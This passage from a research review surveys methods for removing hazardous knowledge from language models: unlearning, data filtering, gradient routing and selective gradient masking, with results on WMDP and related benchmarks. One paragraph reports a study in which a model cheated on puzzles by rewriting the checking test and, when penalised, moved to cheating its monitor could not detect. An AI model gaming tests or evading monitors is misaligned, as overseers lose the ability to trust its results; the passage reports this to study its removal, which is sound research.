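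Researchers typically use WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to measure removal, and MMLU to measure retained ability. A good method lowers the WMDP score to chance and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports near-chance scores on WMDP and a smaller loss on MMLU than more aggressive methods cause.

An average over many subjects can hide a serious loss in one of them. If a test weights 50 subjects equally and unlearning lowers the virology score by 30 points, the average falls by only 0.6 points. *PreUnlearn* (2026) therefore separately measures the loss on the forget set, on closely related texts, and on distant subjects. The loss on related texts serves as a matched contrast, while MMLU alone is closer to a broad one.

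Unlearning causes most of its problems in subjects related to the target. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that standard methods work well when the target is isolated, such as the biographies of invented authors. When the knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses, these methods also damage closely related harmless expertise, as several recent benchmarks confirm.

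*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives the pattern for a simple case, linear regression with gradient ascent on one deleted example. To a first approximation, the extra error on a retained example is proportional to

(x_q · x_f)²,

where x_q is the retained example and x_f is the deleted one. If all the vectors have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.8 suffers 16 times as much as one with an overlap of 0.2. Language models are far more complicated, but *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found a similar trend in them. The closer a retained example's internal representation was to the forget set, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. The paper proposes giving such examples more weight in the retain set.

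Sometimes no choice of weights for the retain set will help. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) asks when a training step Δw can satisfy three conditions:

g_f · Δw ≥ Q, g_r · Δw ≤ 0 and ‖Δw‖ ≤ R.

Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the error on the forget set and the retain set. The step must raise the forget error by at least Q without raising the retain error, and its length can't exceed R. If the angle θ between the gradients is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible rise in the forget error is R‖g_f‖ sin θ. The retain condition doesn't reduce this rise at 90 degrees, but at 10 degrees it leaves only 17% of what would be possible without it. If the largest possible rise is less than Q, no step within the length limit can reach Q without harming retained knowledge. This limit applies to one small step at a time, so it doesn't by itself show how much a model will have lost by the end of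 editing.

The removed knowledge also tends to come back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites many studies in which a little further training undid the unlearning. Even harmless training on unrelated tasks can sometimes restore the knowledge. This suggests the methods often block access to knowledge that is still in the weights, much as an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another. A low score on WMDP right after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

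A developer can avoid this problem by leaving hazardous texts out of the training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this and reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to guessing, while preserving useful abilities. The University of Oxford describes another study in which models trained on filtered data did as well as others on standard tasks and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge.

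However, filtering requires accurate labels for an enormous amount of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of the texts it flagged were harmless. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

### Training a model in separable parts

All of these methods except filtering start with a finished model and depend on how training arranged its abilities. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to influence that arrangement during training. Normally, every training text can change every weight. With gradient routing, researchers choose which parts of the network each text can change, though the whole network can still help predict the text. After training, they delete the part that learned from the unwanted texts.

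In one gradient routing experiment, researchers trained a model so that whenever the next word was "California", it could learn only through one entry of the residual stream in most of its layers. After training, that entry was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers hadn't routed. They call this absorption. Once one part of the network has learned something useful for a subject, the model also uses that part for related texts, so there is less need for other parts to learn the same thing. Gradient routing can therefore tolerate missing labels better than filtering.

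The separation was far from clean in a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP blocks, then deleted those neurons. The model's error rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on general text, so at first the deleted part looked more like a general-purpose component than a store of virology. Brief further training repaired most of the general damage. Even after some retraining on the biology texts, the error on them remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. This is evidence of an effect specific to biology, though a much smaller one than the initial rise in error suggested.

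Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject and handles each text in one of three ways.

| Text | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Only the reserved parts |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts |

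The method in the last row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parts, so deleting them should do less damage to other abilities. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons, and set them to zero after training.

They compared the result with two filtered models. One was trained without biology articles, and the other, more strictly filtered, was also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment. The masked model did worse on biology than either of them. On the three related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the other. On general subjects, it did slightly worse than a model trained normally on everything, a loss equivalent to training with about 5% less computing power.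 Recovering the biology took about seven times as much further training as after RMU, and the same amount as after strict filtering.

In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million tokens, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about 1 million. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But even the Wikipedia model is tiny by current standards. The researchers measured only prediction error, because models this small can't do meaningfully well on tests such as WMDP.

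Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each category of dangerous knowledge gets its own module, which a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for others. They found evidence that one such model can replace several models, each trained without a different category of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

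Routing can also separate a behaviour from an ability. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons to an existing 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor detected one of three kinds of cheating, and training on the attempts it flagged could change only one of the two sets.

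After the researchers removed that set of neurons, the model hardly ever cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the training. When they penalised the flagged attempts instead, the model switched to a kind of cheating the monitor couldn't detect and used it in about 26% of attempts. A model with the same extra neurons but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the researchers removed those neurons.

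### What each approach assumes

The approaches differ in what has to be separable for them to work.

| Approach | What has to be separable | What happens if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact editing | The fact's key and all other keys | Facts with overlapping keys also change |
| Null-space editing | The fact's key and the protected keys | The edit fails, or does more damage to unprotected inputs |
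| Unlearning | Weight changes that harm the target and those that harm its neighbours | Related subjects suffer |
| Data filtering | Hazardous and useful texts | Useful texts are lost, or hazardous ones remain |
| Gradient routing | The target and other abilities, after training has pushed them apart | Deleting the reserved part harms other abilities |

The weakest assumption is that a whole component of an ordinary model serves one purpose. Li and Subramani point out that if many tasks use the same MLP blocks, editing a matrix to change one fact may affect other behaviours. Freezing or editing a fixed set of "safety" weights may have the same problem, since the searches for a safety region failed. Null-space editing and unlearning require only that shared weights contain separable directions. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but researchers can check it only against the examples in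 their protected or retain sets.

Gradient routing relies the least on how a model would organise itself, but a developer has to choose the target before training. Keeping two subjects in separate parts of the network also can't remove a real dependence between them. When Shilov and colleagues left only the biology articles out of the training data, the model also became worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, although it was trained on every article labelled with those subjects. Some of a model's performance on medicine seems to come from training on biology.
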